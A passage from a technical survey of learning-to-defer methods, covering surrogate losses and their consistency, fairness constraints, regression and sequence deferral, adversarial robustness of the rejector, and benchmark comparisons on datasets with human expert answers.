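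In 2025, Mao and colleagues proved that a cost-sensitive loss for two options is realizable-consistent and has a consistency bound. In this loss, each option's cost multiplies a term that discourages choosing that option. With the logistic loss, the formula is the same as the rejector loss that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2022, so the repair for one expert already existed, but without this proof.

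For $n$ options, counting the classifier as one of them, the 2025 loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa_i-n+2\Big)\Psi(p_j),$$

where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function such as $-\log u$ or $1-u$. If exactly one option is right, it has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, as in ordinary classification. If two of three options are right, however, the wrong one has weight $-1$. With $\Psi=-\log u$, the loss then falls without limit as the wrong option's output goes to zero. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore assumes that at most one option is right on any case. That excludes easy cases, which the classifier and the experts all get right.

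With $\Psi(u)=1-u$, the assumption is unnecessary. The loss then equals $\sum_j\kappa_jp_j$ plus a term that does not depend on the rejector. As in the single-stage setting, scaling up the scores of a perfect rule brings this sum to zero, but the gradient is small on badly misjudged cases.

The 2025 experiments used $-\log u$ and three options with separate areas of expertise. System accuracy rose from 92.92% with the 2023 loss to 93.34% on CIFAR-10, from 67.99% to 68.70% on CIFAR-100, from 96.30% to 96.47% on SVHN, and from 45.81% to 46.62% on Tiny ImageNet.

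### Alternating between the two parts

A designer can also retrain the classifier on the cases that the deferral rule leaves to it. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) do this with a limit $\beta$ on the share of inputs that go to the expert. They show that, for any fixed classifier, the best rule defers where the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than some threshold. The threshold works like a deferral cost and rises as the limit gets tighter. This result assumes that each individual input is rare. In the earlier example with inputs A, B and C, the threshold rule would defer only A, although deferring B and C is better.

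They also give a condition under which a classifier trained alone is suboptimal in the system. The gradient of its average loss is the sum of $G_{\text{keep}}$, from the inputs it keeps, and $G_{\text{defer}}$, from the inputs that go to the expert. At the optimum for the classifier alone, $G_{\text{keep}}+G_{\text{defer}}=0$. If $G_{\text{defer}}$ is not zero, neither is $G_{\text{keep}}$, so a small change in the weights would lower the training loss on the kept inputs, though accuracy may not improve.

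Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on all cases.
2. Rank the cases by the classifier's loss minus the expert's loss. Set aside those with the largest positive differences, up to a share $\beta$.
3. Continue training the classifier on the remaining cases, then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, train a separate network to predict which cases to defer.

With small enough gradient steps, the loss falls in every round. For convex losses, Okati and colleagues also bound how far the result can be from the best possible one:

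$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Here $H$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$ limit its curvature. If all three are 1 and $\beta=1/2$, the bound is 16, so it guarantees little.

Step 2 uses the true label and the expert's actual answer, which the deployed system will not have. Suppose the classifier and the expert are each right half the time at some input, independently. Choosing whichever is right in each case gives an error rate of 25%, but any rule based on $x$ alone gives 50%. Training can therefore rely on a split of cases between the classifier and the expert that no rejector can reproduce.

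Charusaie and Samadi proved in 2024 that reducing each training case to a single "defer" or "keep" label can lose essential information. Two possible distributions at a single input illustrate this:

| Distribution | Expert only right | Classifier only right | Both right | Both wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| Second | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Defer |

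If the procedure marks a case "defer" only when the expert alone is right, it marks a third of the cases in both distributions, but the best choice differs between them. In each distribution, the best choice has an error rate of 1/3 and the opposite choice has an error rate of 2/3. The 2022 rejector loss avoids this problem because it uses the classifier's and the expert's mistakes separately.

In Okati and colleagues' 2021 experiments, alternating training beat several competing methods on content moderation and scientific image data. Charusaie and colleagues say its empirical performance matches that of the 2020 cross-entropy surrogate.

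### Constraints on the whole system

Charusaie and Samadi fix the estimated probabilities but let the classifier's decisions change. This is useful when the system must satisfy constraints, such as a limit on deferral or equal treatment of two demographic groups. Their method builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Under this lemma, the test with the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold.

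In their generalization, each option $i$ has an accuracy score $\psi_{0,i}(x)$, its probability of being right. It also has a score $\psi_{l,i}(x)$ for how much it adds to constraint $l$. If the constraints are feasible with some room to spare, the best rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\psi_{0,i}(x)-\sum_l k_l\,\psi_{l,i}(x),$$

and randomizes only when options tie. The constants $k_l$ are the same for all inputs. For a limit on deferral, the constraint score is 1 for deferring and 0 for every class. The system then defers when $\max_y\eta_y(x)\le a(x)-k$, so the limit acts as a deferral cost.

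Demographic parity requires the system to answer "yes" equally often in two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and group 1 currently has more positive answers. The rule subtracts some amount from the score of "yes" in group 1 and adds the same amount in group 2. It adjusts the defer score in proportion to the probability that the expert would say "yes". Take an amount of 0.1, class probabilities of 0.46 for "no" and 0.54 for "yes", and an expert who is right with probability 0.56 and says "yes" with probability 0.7:

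| Group | "No" | "Yes" | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | Defer |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 | Answer "yes" |

Fitting a fair classifier first and a rejector afterwards does not solve this problem. Suppose the classifier and the expert would each accept half of each group. The system defers nobody in group 2, but in group 1 it defers everyone the classifier would refuse. If the expert accepts half of those people, the system accepts 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 2.

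With a single constraint, finding $k$ only requires finding the root of a monotone function, which Charusaie and Samadi estimate on validation data. On new cases, the deferral rule can exceed the constraint by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ validation cases and one that accounts for errors in the estimated probabilities.

The method was tested in 2024 on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants that includes human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 cases. It produced smaller racial disparities than a mixture loss with a fairness penalty or a jointly trained system with adjusted thresholds, but it was not necessarily more accurate when disparity was ignored. Another test used 1.6 million income records and a simulated expert that was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for others. On test data, the system kept differences in error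 rates within the chosen limits, and its accuracy rose as the limits were loosened.

### When joint training gains anything

Two-stage training reproduces the Bayes rule when data are unlimited and the classifier family contains the best unrestricted classifier. Joint training can help only when the family is too limited or there is too little data.

The worst-case bounds of Charusaie and colleagues concern the first of these conditions. The example at the end of the previous section, where the classifier must give the same answer to every input, shows how large the gap can be. This classifier family has VC dimension 1, so the lower bound $1/(d(\mathcal H)+1)$ is one half. The gap in the example approaches this bound as the two groups become equally common.

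Theory also supports the advantage that two-stage training has when expert predictions are scarce. Let $n_l$ be the number of cases with an expert prediction and $n_u$ the number without. Charusaie and colleagues bounded the error of both approaches, assuming that the family contains the best classifier. The term for the classifier's complexity is

$$\mathfrak R_{n_u}(\mathcal H)\ \text{for two-stage training},\qquad \mathfrak R_{n_l}(\mathcal H)\ \text{for joint training}.$$

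With 1,000 expert predictions and 49,000 other labeled cases, this term is typically about seven times smaller for two-stage training. The terms for the rejector still depend on $n_l$, so both approaches need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ expert predictions, up to a logarithmic factor, to get an error within $\epsilon$ of the best. The assumption also favors two-stage training because it removes the capacity advantage of joint training.

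The experiments described earlier broadly agree with this analysis. In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 tests, joint training helped most with few training images and with linear models, though the linear result held for only one variant of their loss. These tests differ in more than the size of the classifier. The 2022 CIFAR-10 test by Charusaie and colleagues better isolates the effect of classifier size because they kept the rejector's complexity the same. In that test, the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew.

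They also tried a compromise for the case where few images have expert predictions, first training the network on all the labels and then training it jointly on the images with expert predictions. This improved on plain joint training, but two-stage training was still better when expert predictions were scarce. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* also trains the two parts separately because of limited data.

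Another option is to choose which expert predictions to collect. Charusaie and colleagues keep a set of candidate models of when the expert errs and ask the expert only about cases where the candidates' predictions differ. The remaining model then predicts whether the expert is correct on the other cases, so joint training can use them all. If a perfect system exists and some candidate predicts the expert's mistakes exactly, the number of expert predictions needed grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. An expert who errs at random would violate the second condition.

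### Attacks on the deferral rule

The rejector in a two-stage system gives attackers another component to target. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) showed that small, deliberate changes to an input can make the rejector choose a worse option or favor a particular expert. Someone could profit from steering cases to an expert who is paid per case. Making the classifier and the experts robust does not prevent these attacks, because the rejector decides first.

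Montreuil and colleagues' defense, SARD, trains the rejector against the most harmful change to each input within a small fixed distance. They proved that its loss is Bayes-consistent for the worst-case deferral loss and has a consistency bound. In their experiments on classification, regression and combined tasks, the attacks strongly affected earlier two-stage methods, while SARD was much more robust. The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen distance and does not protect the experts' own predictions.

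### Experts who also receive advice

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* extends two-stage routing to systems that can buy information for the expert. A fraud detector might request payment details, or a language model might receive retrieved passages. The experts stay fixed, and the system chooses both an expert and a source of advice before seeing the advice. For each expert, the best rule finds the source with the lowest expected loss, counting no advice as an option, and then chooses the expert for whom that loss is lowest.

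Multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice does not reproduce this rule. Suppose expert 1 has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. With exponential losses, however, the lowest advice loss for an expert is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore picks expert 2, because the high cost with advice raises expert 1's loss even though expert 1 would never use that advice.

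Scoring every pair of expert and source with a cross-entropy surrogate is consistent, but it wastes data when most training records lack some of the advice. The 2026 paper instead uses one expert without advice as a reference, since that expert's mistakes are known on every labeled record. The paper estimates each pair's error rate separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If a pair errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$.

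Suppose one record in four includes this pair's advice, the fees total 0.1, and the surrogate's upper limit on costs is 1.2. The variance of the estimated cost from $n$ records is then $3.07/n$ with the pairwise surrogate and, in large samples, about $0.52/n$ with the reference method. Most of the difference comes from random variation in how many records include the advice.

The measured gains in decisions were smaller. At one fee level on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, the average error plus fees was 0.576 with the reference method and 0.584 with the pairwise surrogate. On a fraud dataset, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. Both comparisons used all the advice during training. With a fixed budget for advice, spreading it over more records gave a lower average loss at all nine FEVER budgets than buying every source for fewer records. At the two smallest budgets, though, the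 pairwise surrogate did better than either version of the reference method.

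## Deferral losses for regression and structured outputs

In regression the label is a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The model outputs one number instead of a score for each class, so there are no class scores to add a "defer" score to. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, also point out that this number doesn't measure confidence. A forecast of 12 days is not more certain than a forecast of 3. Errors also differ in size and may have no upper limit, so a weight like $1-\kappa$, which the classification surrogates use, can become negative.

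### The best rule for squared error

With squared error, the deferral loss on one case is

$$L_{\text{def}}=(h(x)-y)^2\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=0]+\big((m-y)^2+c\big)\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=1].$$

As in classification, unrestricted functions allow us to minimize at each $x$ separately. Let $\mu(x)$ be the mean of the label given $x$. The expected squared error of an answer $h(x)$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-y)^2\mid x\big]=(h(x)-\mu(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

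The best answer is therefore the mean, and the error that remains is the variance of the label. The best rule defers exactly when

$$\mathbb E\big[(m-y)^2\mid x\big]+c\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a patient will stay 2, 4 or 9 days with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 4 days and the variance is 7. Expert A is always off by 2 days. Expert B is exactly right 60% of the time and off by 5 days otherwise. The best choice depends on how we measure error:

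| Expected error | Best model answer | Expert A | Expert B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.5 (answer 2) | 1 | 0.4 | Expert B |
| Absolute | 2 (any answer from 2 to 4) | 2 | 2 | All tie |
| Squared | 7 (answer 4) | 4 | 10 | Expert A |

With squared error, consulting expert A is worthwhile for any fee below 3. Expert B isn't worth consulting even for free, because its occasional large mistakes outweigh its exact answers.

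Expanding the expert's squared error gives another form of the rule. The system should defer when

$$\big(\mathbb E[m\mid x]-\mu(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(m\mid x)+c\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,y\mid x).$$

As in classification, an expert who sees only $x$ cannot beat the best model, because the covariance is then zero.

### Choosing which training cases go to people

An early approach chose training cases instead of learning a deferral rule directly. De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Out of $N$ training cases, a set $S$ containing at most a share $\beta$ goes to people, whose error on case $i$ is $c_i$. The objective is

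$$\min_{w,\,S}\;\sum_{i\in S}c_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\Big[(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2\Big]\quad\text{with }|S|\le\beta N.$$

For any fixed $S$, a closed formula gives the best weights, but choosing $S$ is NP-hard. To prove this, De and colleagues consider a setting where people make no mistakes, the penalty is zero, and the labels follow a linear rule except on at most $\beta N$ corrupted cases. Solving the problem then means finding the corrupted cases, a known NP-hard problem in robust regression. Squared error is convex, so the difficulty comes entirely from searching for $S$ and the weights jointly.

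Their greedy method starts with an empty $S$. At each step it tries moving every remaining case to $S$, refits the weights each time, and keeps the move that lowers the objective most. Assigning half of 400 cases this way takes about 60,000 small regressions.

Under certain conditions the greedy method has a guarantee in terms of a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the problem departs from diminishing returns. It achieves at least a fraction $(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$ of the best possible reduction in the logarithm of the objective. (The published theorem applies this fraction to minus the logarithm itself. That quantity is negative here, so the printed version would promise a result better than the optimum.)

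The conditions are restrictive. Each $c_i$ must be below $\gamma y_i^2$ for some $\gamma<1$, and $\lambda$ must exceed $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_i\|x_i\|^2$. A penalty that large shrinks the ordinary least-squares weights to less than $1-\gamma$ of their size. For example, if human errors can reach half of the squared label, the penalty must shrink the weights by more than half.

Under these conditions, assigning any case to people lowers the objective, because each case the model keeps adds a penalty. The method therefore always assigns people as many cases as it is allowed to, even when they are less accurate than the model. In 2019 tests on retinal images, with simulated people who were accurate on only some of the images, system error fell at first and then rose once the method assigned people more images than they could judge well. When the simulated errors were spread over all the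 images, system error leveled off once people received about 30% of them.

For new cases, a separate model must predict whether each case resembles those in $S$. As with the alternating method of Okati and colleagues, the training split depends on labels that the deployed system will not have. If a training case is in $S$ only because its label was unusually noisy, its features may not indicate that noise.

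### Surrogates for one expert

For one expert, Mao and colleagues use a rejector score $r(x)$ and a decreasing function $\phi$ such as the logistic loss. If a positive score means "defer", their surrogate is

$$(h(x)-y)^2\,\phi(r(x))+\big((m-y)^2+c\big)\,\phi(-r(x)).$$

This loss replaces the 0-1 errors in the 2022 rejector loss of Narasimhan and colleagues with squared errors. It works for both single-stage and two-stage training.

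For a predictor that answers with the mean, the optimal score satisfies

$$\sigma(r(x))=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)+\mathbb E[(m-y)^2\mid x]+c}.$$

In the hospital example this is $7/11\approx0.64$ for expert A, so the system defers. For expert B it is $7/17\approx0.41$, so the model answers.

The mixture loss and the multiclass losses of Ni and colleagues are inconsistent because they compare the expert's error with a surrogate for the classifier's error. In regression, squared error is the target loss, and gradient methods can minimize it directly, so the expert's error can be compared with the predictor's actual error. The best $h(x)$ is the mean of $y$ given $x$, whatever the rejector's score.

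For one expert without a fee, the scaling argument from classification also applies, so the surrogate is realizable-consistent, but it is not jointly convex. If the expert is exactly right, the loss is zero when the predictor is also right and $r=-5$, and 0.67 when the predictor is off by 10 and $r=5$. Halfway between these settings, the loss is 17.3.

### Several experts

With $J$ experts, let $\kappa_0$ be the predictor's squared error and $\kappa_j$ expert $j$'s squared error plus any fee. A softmax over the $J+1$ options gives outputs $p_0,\dots,p_J$. Rewriting the deferral loss in terms of the options the system does not choose leads to the single-stage surrogate

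$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\Big(\sum_{k\neq i}\kappa_k\Big)\big(-\log_2 p_i\big)-(J-1)\,\kappa_0.$$

Each option's weight is the sum of the other options' costs, so it is never negative, and the option with the lowest cost has the largest weight. The two-stage surrogate omits the last term, which is constant when the predictor is fixed.

As with the additive surrogate for classification, adding experts brings the optimal outputs closer together without changing their order. With expert A alone, the optimal outputs are 0.36 for the model and 0.64 for the expert. Adding 18 experts, each with an expected squared error of 10, changes the outputs to 0.0507 for the model, 0.0515 for expert A and 0.0499 for each added expert.

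Extra experts also reduce the benefit of joint training. In the single-stage surrogate, the predictor's squared error has weight

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log_2 p_j-(J-1).$$

With one expert, this weight goes to zero as the system becomes certain to defer, so the case stops affecting the predictor's training. With two experts the weight is never below 1, and with three it is never below 2.75, so the predictor is still trained to fit cases that an expert will answer. Replacing $-\log_2 p_i$ with $1-p_i$, an option that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* considers for classification, would reduce the weight to $p_0$ but bring back the weak gradients of mean absolute error.

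Mao and colleagues proved consistency bounds for both versions. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the predictor's excess squared error and $\epsilon_2$ the rejector's excess surrogate loss. For two-stage training with unrestricted functions, the excess deferral loss is at most

$$\epsilon_1+\sqrt{2J\Big(\bar\kappa_0+\sum_{j=1}^J\bar\kappa_j\Big)\epsilon_2},$$

where $\bar\kappa_i$ is an upper limit on the cost of option $i$. The corresponding bound for classification contains the square root of the classifier's excess cross-entropy, whereas here the predictor's error enters directly.

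The bound requires errors to have an upper limit, and it grows with that limit. If hospital stays range from 0 to 30 days, squared errors can reach 900. With one expert and $\epsilon_2=0.01$, the rejector's term is then 6, almost as large as the variance of 7 in the example. The same argument works with expected costs in place of maximum costs. If the expected costs were 7 and 4 at every input, the term would be only 0.47.

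The 2024 experiments used three small public datasets, with linear models for the predictor and the rejector. The experts were neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The table gives the system's mean squared error without fees, averaged over three random splits:

| 2024 test | Linear model alone | One expert, single-stage / two-stage | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
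| Airfoil noise | 23.35 | 18.98 / 18.64 | 13.16 / 13.33 | 8.53 / 8.81 |
| Housing prices | 22.72 | 14.85 / 16.26 | 14.75 / 14.82 | 12.43 / 12.02 |
| Concrete strength | 120.20 | 104.38 / 114.73 | 41.08 / 44.46 | 37.83 / 36.75 |

Single-stage training had the lower error in 14 of 18 comparisons, including those with fees, but many differences were small compared with the variation between splits. As in the 2023 classification tests, the results don't include the error of each expert on its own, so they cannot show whether routing beats always using the best network.

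### Comparison with a fixed rejection cost

If rejecting a case has a fixed cost $c$, the best rule under squared error rejects when $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\ge c$. Mao and colleagues show that their single-expert surrogate then becomes $(h(x)-y)^2\phi(r(x))+c\,\phi(-r(x))$, a loss that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Training with this loss requires no expert predictions. The cost must be in the same units as the squared error, so measuring length of stay in hours instead of days would multiply the appropriate cost by 576.

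Rejecting inputs at a fixed cost can send the wrong ones to an expert. Suppose half the inputs have a label variance of 7 and an expert error of 10, and the other half have a variance of 3 and an expert error of 1. Rejecting at a cost of 5 defers the first half, and the average squared error is $(10+3)/2=6.5$. Never deferring gives an error of 5, and the best deferral rule, which defers only the second half, gives 4.

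### Deferring a whole output with several parts

Some outputs have several parts. An object detector, for example, names each object and draws a box around it. A system can defer the whole output to one expert, or defer only some parts. Deferring parts can save effort and use each expert's strengths, but the parts must still fit together. A box from one detector is of little use with a class name from another if the box and the name are for different objects.

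Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, defer the whole output. For a class and a number, the cost of option $i$ is

$$\kappa_i=\lambda_{\text{cla}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{class wrong}]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\ell_{\text{reg}}+\beta_i,$$

where $\ell_{\text{reg}}$ is the regression error, $\beta_i$ is the fee, and the two $\lambda$ weights set the importance of each part. The best rule picks the option with the lowest expected total. The surrogate has the same form as the two-stage regression surrogate, with these costs. They proved that it is Bayes-consistent if the predictor's own excess cost also goes to zero, and that it has a consistency bound that uses expected instead of maximum costs.

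They tested it on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of objects, using detectors of three sizes. Scores are mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding, naming and locating objects correctly. The small model alone scored 39.5 and the largest expert 52.8. At one setting of the deferral penalty, the small model kept 48% of the images, the largest expert took the rest, and the system scored 49.1. A random split in the same proportions would score roughly 46.4. Excluding the rejector, the system used about 54% of the computation needed to run the largest expert on every image. It never scored higher than the largest expert, so its advantage over that expert was that it used less computation.

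Another test used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die during the next visit and how long the current stay would last. The two simulated experts were each right about different groups of patients for each task. The last column below is the equally weighted sum of the classification error and the length-of-stay error.

| 2024 test | Mortality accuracy | Length-of-stay error | Combined cost |
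|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| Rejector trained for mortality only | 71.3% | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| Rejector trained for length of stay only | 50.7% | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Joint rejector | 70.0% | 1.28 | 1.58 |

The joint rejector is best if one expert must provide both answers. But the two answers can come from different sources, and using each specialized rejector for its own task would give a combined cost of $0.287+1.18\approx1.47$, lower than the joint rejector's. Deferring the tasks independently would therefore have been better in this test, provided that asking for one answer at a time adds no cost, although Montreuil and colleagues argue that independent deferral may be suboptimal.

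Extractive question answering also has an output with linked parts, the start and end positions of a passage copied from a text. Montreuil and colleagues applied two-stage deferral to this task in separate work in 2024. Their general surrogate also covers the task, since it accepts any bounded cost. The choice of cost can change the decision, however. Suppose a model gets both positions right 60% of the time and both wrong otherwise, while an expert gets exactly one position wrong half the time and both right otherwise. If the cost is the number of wrong positions, the expected cost is 0.8 for the model and 0.5 for the expert, so the system should defer. If any inexact passage counts as one error, the expected costs are 0.4 and 0.5, so the model should answer.

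### Deferring part of a sequence

Deferring an entire long output, such as a summary, because of a few bad words is wasteful. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) propose two ways to defer only part of an output, both for a predictor that is already trained.

Token-level deferral makes a new decision for each token, a word or piece of a word. At step $j$, the rejector sees the input and the tokens so far, which may come from the model or the expert. If $\ell_j$ is the model's loss on the next token and $c_j$ the cost of asking the expert for it, the surrogate for a sequence of length $L$ is

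$$\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\ell_j\,\phi(r_j)+c_j\,\phi(-r_j)\Big].$$

One-time deferral is for experts who can't supply single tokens but can complete a partial output. The rejector picks one point $i$ from a set of allowed points, and the expert produces everything from there on. Let $\kappa_i$ be the total cost of handing over at point $i$, and let $\psi(i,g(x))$ be a consistent classification loss such as cross-entropy. The surrogate is

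$$\sum_i\big(\max_k\kappa_k-\kappa_i\big)\,\psi(i,g(x)),$$

which is the cost-sensitive form that Mozannar and Sontag used in 2020, with handover points in place of classes.

Rayan and Tewari proved that both surrogates are Bayes-consistent for a fixed predictor, and they bounded the error from training on finite data. The token-level theorem assumes that asking the expert always has a positive cost. It doesn't cover their summarization test, where the cost was zero whenever the expert's token appeared in the reference summary. The two-option argument above doesn't need this assumption.

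Two experiments measured how much each method improved the trade-off between error and the number of deferred tokens, compared with deferring at random. In one, a small language model summarized text and could defer to a larger model. In the other, a neural network looked for the shortest route through 50 cities and could leave the rest of the route to an exact solver.

| Improvement over random deferral (2025 test) | Summaries | Routes |
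|---|---|---|
| Best method that defers whole outputs | 0.35% | 6.23% |
| One-time deferral | 2.35% | 11.52% |
| Token-level, threshold on model confidence | 5.48% | – |
| Token-level, trained rejector | 7.63% | – |
| Best possible | 15.48% | 100% |

For summaries, most of the gain came from deciding token by token, since a simple confidence threshold already achieved 5.48%. The result for one-time deferral of summaries is uncertain because its standard deviation over five runs was 4 points. Allowing a handover at every position was not best in either test. Neighboring positions have nearly the same cost, so the extra options add little information.

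A rejector that minimizes each token's loss separately ignores how that token affects later ones. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, made this criticism of earlier deferral methods, which they call myopic. Suppose an output has two tokens, each error adds 1 to the loss, and each deferral adds 0.15. The model gets the first token wrong 30% of the time, and the expert gets it wrong 20% of the time. A rejector that considers only this token would leave it to the model, since 0.30 is less than 0.35. But suppose the model gets the second token wrong 90% of the time after a wrong first token and 10% of the time after a right one. If the model produces the second token, deferring the first to the expert reduces the total expected loss from 0.64 to 0.61.

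Joshi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to compare the long-term value of deferring now with that of waiting one more step. The token-level surrogate includes no such comparison. Its consistency guarantee also assumes a fixed predictor, so it does not cover training the predictor and the rejector together on sequences.

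## What experiments with simulated and real experts show

Consistency describes how a loss behaves at or near its minimum, so only experiments can show how well the losses work with limited data and imperfect training. Each test case needs an input, a correct label and an expert's answer. Few public datasets contain expert answers, so researchers often simulate the answers.

The most common simulated expert, which Mozannar and Sontag used in 2020, correctly labels images from $k$ classes of a dataset and guesses on the rest. Mozannar and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 version CIFAR-K. Researchers know this expert's accuracy on every image, can generate as many answers as they want, and can vary its strength.

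A model can also serve as the expert. It might be a larger network, a network trained on particular classes, or one that receives extra inputs, such as the patient's age in Verma and Nalisnick's skin lesion test. A model's mistakes are less regular than those of a class-based simulation. But if the expert model was trained on the same cases as the deferral system, it will be unusually accurate on them, and the rejector may learn to defer to it too often.

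### Separating the expert from the truth

Five datasets with human answers appear repeatedly in deferral research. The table follows the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues gave in 2023. (Several papers spell COMPAS as "COMPASS".)

| Dataset | Cases | Task | Correct label | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | Name one of 10 kinds of object | Original image label | Separate human label |
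| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 | Name one of 16 kinds of object, at four noise levels | Original image label | Separate human label |
| HateSpeech | 25,000 | Sort posts into 3 classes | Consensus of annotators | One annotator, at random |
| Chest X-rays | 4,000 | Detect a condition (four versions) | Consensus of annotators | One annotator, at random |
| COMPAS | 1,000 | Predict reoffending | Whether the person reoffended | Separate human prediction |

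A consensus label can make experts look more accurate than they are if their own answers counted toward it. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority of the three 84% of the time, but would agree with the majority of three other such annotators only 74% of the time. Even annotators who guessed at random would each agree with their own majority 75% of the time. A system trained on such data may defer too often, and its measured accuracy on deferred cases will be too high.

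Drawing a random annotator for each case also makes the expert accuracy $a(x)$ the average accuracy of the group rather than that of one person. If one annotator is good at something the others find difficult, that strength mostly disappears in the average, but a system that deferred to that person would need to learn it.

### Accuracy, coverage and budgets

System accuracy does not show how much work the expert does. Suppose two systems each handle 100 cases with the help of an expert who is right 90% of the time:

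| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answers | 90, of which 83 right | 30, of which 29 right |
| Expert's answers | 10, of which 9 right | 70, of which 63 right |
| System accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Coverage | 90% | 30% |

With a fee of 0.1 per consultation, the average deferral loss is 0.09 for A and 0.15 for B. If the expert has time for only ten cases, A is unaffected, but B has to answer 60 more cases itself. If it gets 70% of those right, its accuracy falls to 80%. Accuracy under a deferral budget measures this effect.

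In 2023, Cao and colleagues compared the cross-entropy surrogate with asymmetric softmax on CIFAR-10H. The cross-entropy surrogate had a system error of 3.82% and coverage of 41%, while asymmetric softmax had a system error of 3.65% and coverage of 94%.

Their budget figures may be too high, however. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect whether one condition was present. With at most 10% of cases going to the expert, they report system errors of 72% to 78% for the four losses they compared. Tossing a coin for the other 90% would give a system error below 50%. The evaluation may have counted many reassigned cases as errors instead of using the classifier's best guess. If so, the budget figures for their other datasets are also too high.

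Many papers plot system accuracy against coverage by varying the deferral threshold. Mozannar and colleagues varied it on the test cases. The resulting curve shows how well the scores rank cases, but a deployed system needs a threshold chosen in advance. Papers that check calibration usually report the expected calibration error (ECE).

### The 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on seven datasets: the five with human answers, CIFAR-K, and synthetic data for linear models. Six of the methods were their realizable surrogate, the cross-entropy surrogate, the one-vs-all loss, the confidence comparison, the mixture loss, and the alternating method of Okati and colleagues. The seventh, selective prediction, defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold and uses the expert's answers only to set that threshold.

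All methods used the same learning rate and number of training passes. Each experiment used five random splits, with 70% of cases for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The realizable and cross-entropy surrogates had an extra parameter tuned on validation data.

| System accuracy, % (2023 test) | Realizable | Cross-entropy | One-vs-all | Selective prediction | Confidence comparison | Alternating | Mixture |
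|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-K, $k=5$ | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 62.1 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| HateSpeech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
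| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 60.4 |
| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |

With simulated experts on CIFAR-K, the realizable surrogate beat the second-best method by 0.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 2.8. With human answers, no method was consistently best. Selective prediction had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks, although it learns nothing about the expert's strengths. The realizable surrogate had the highest accuracy on three.

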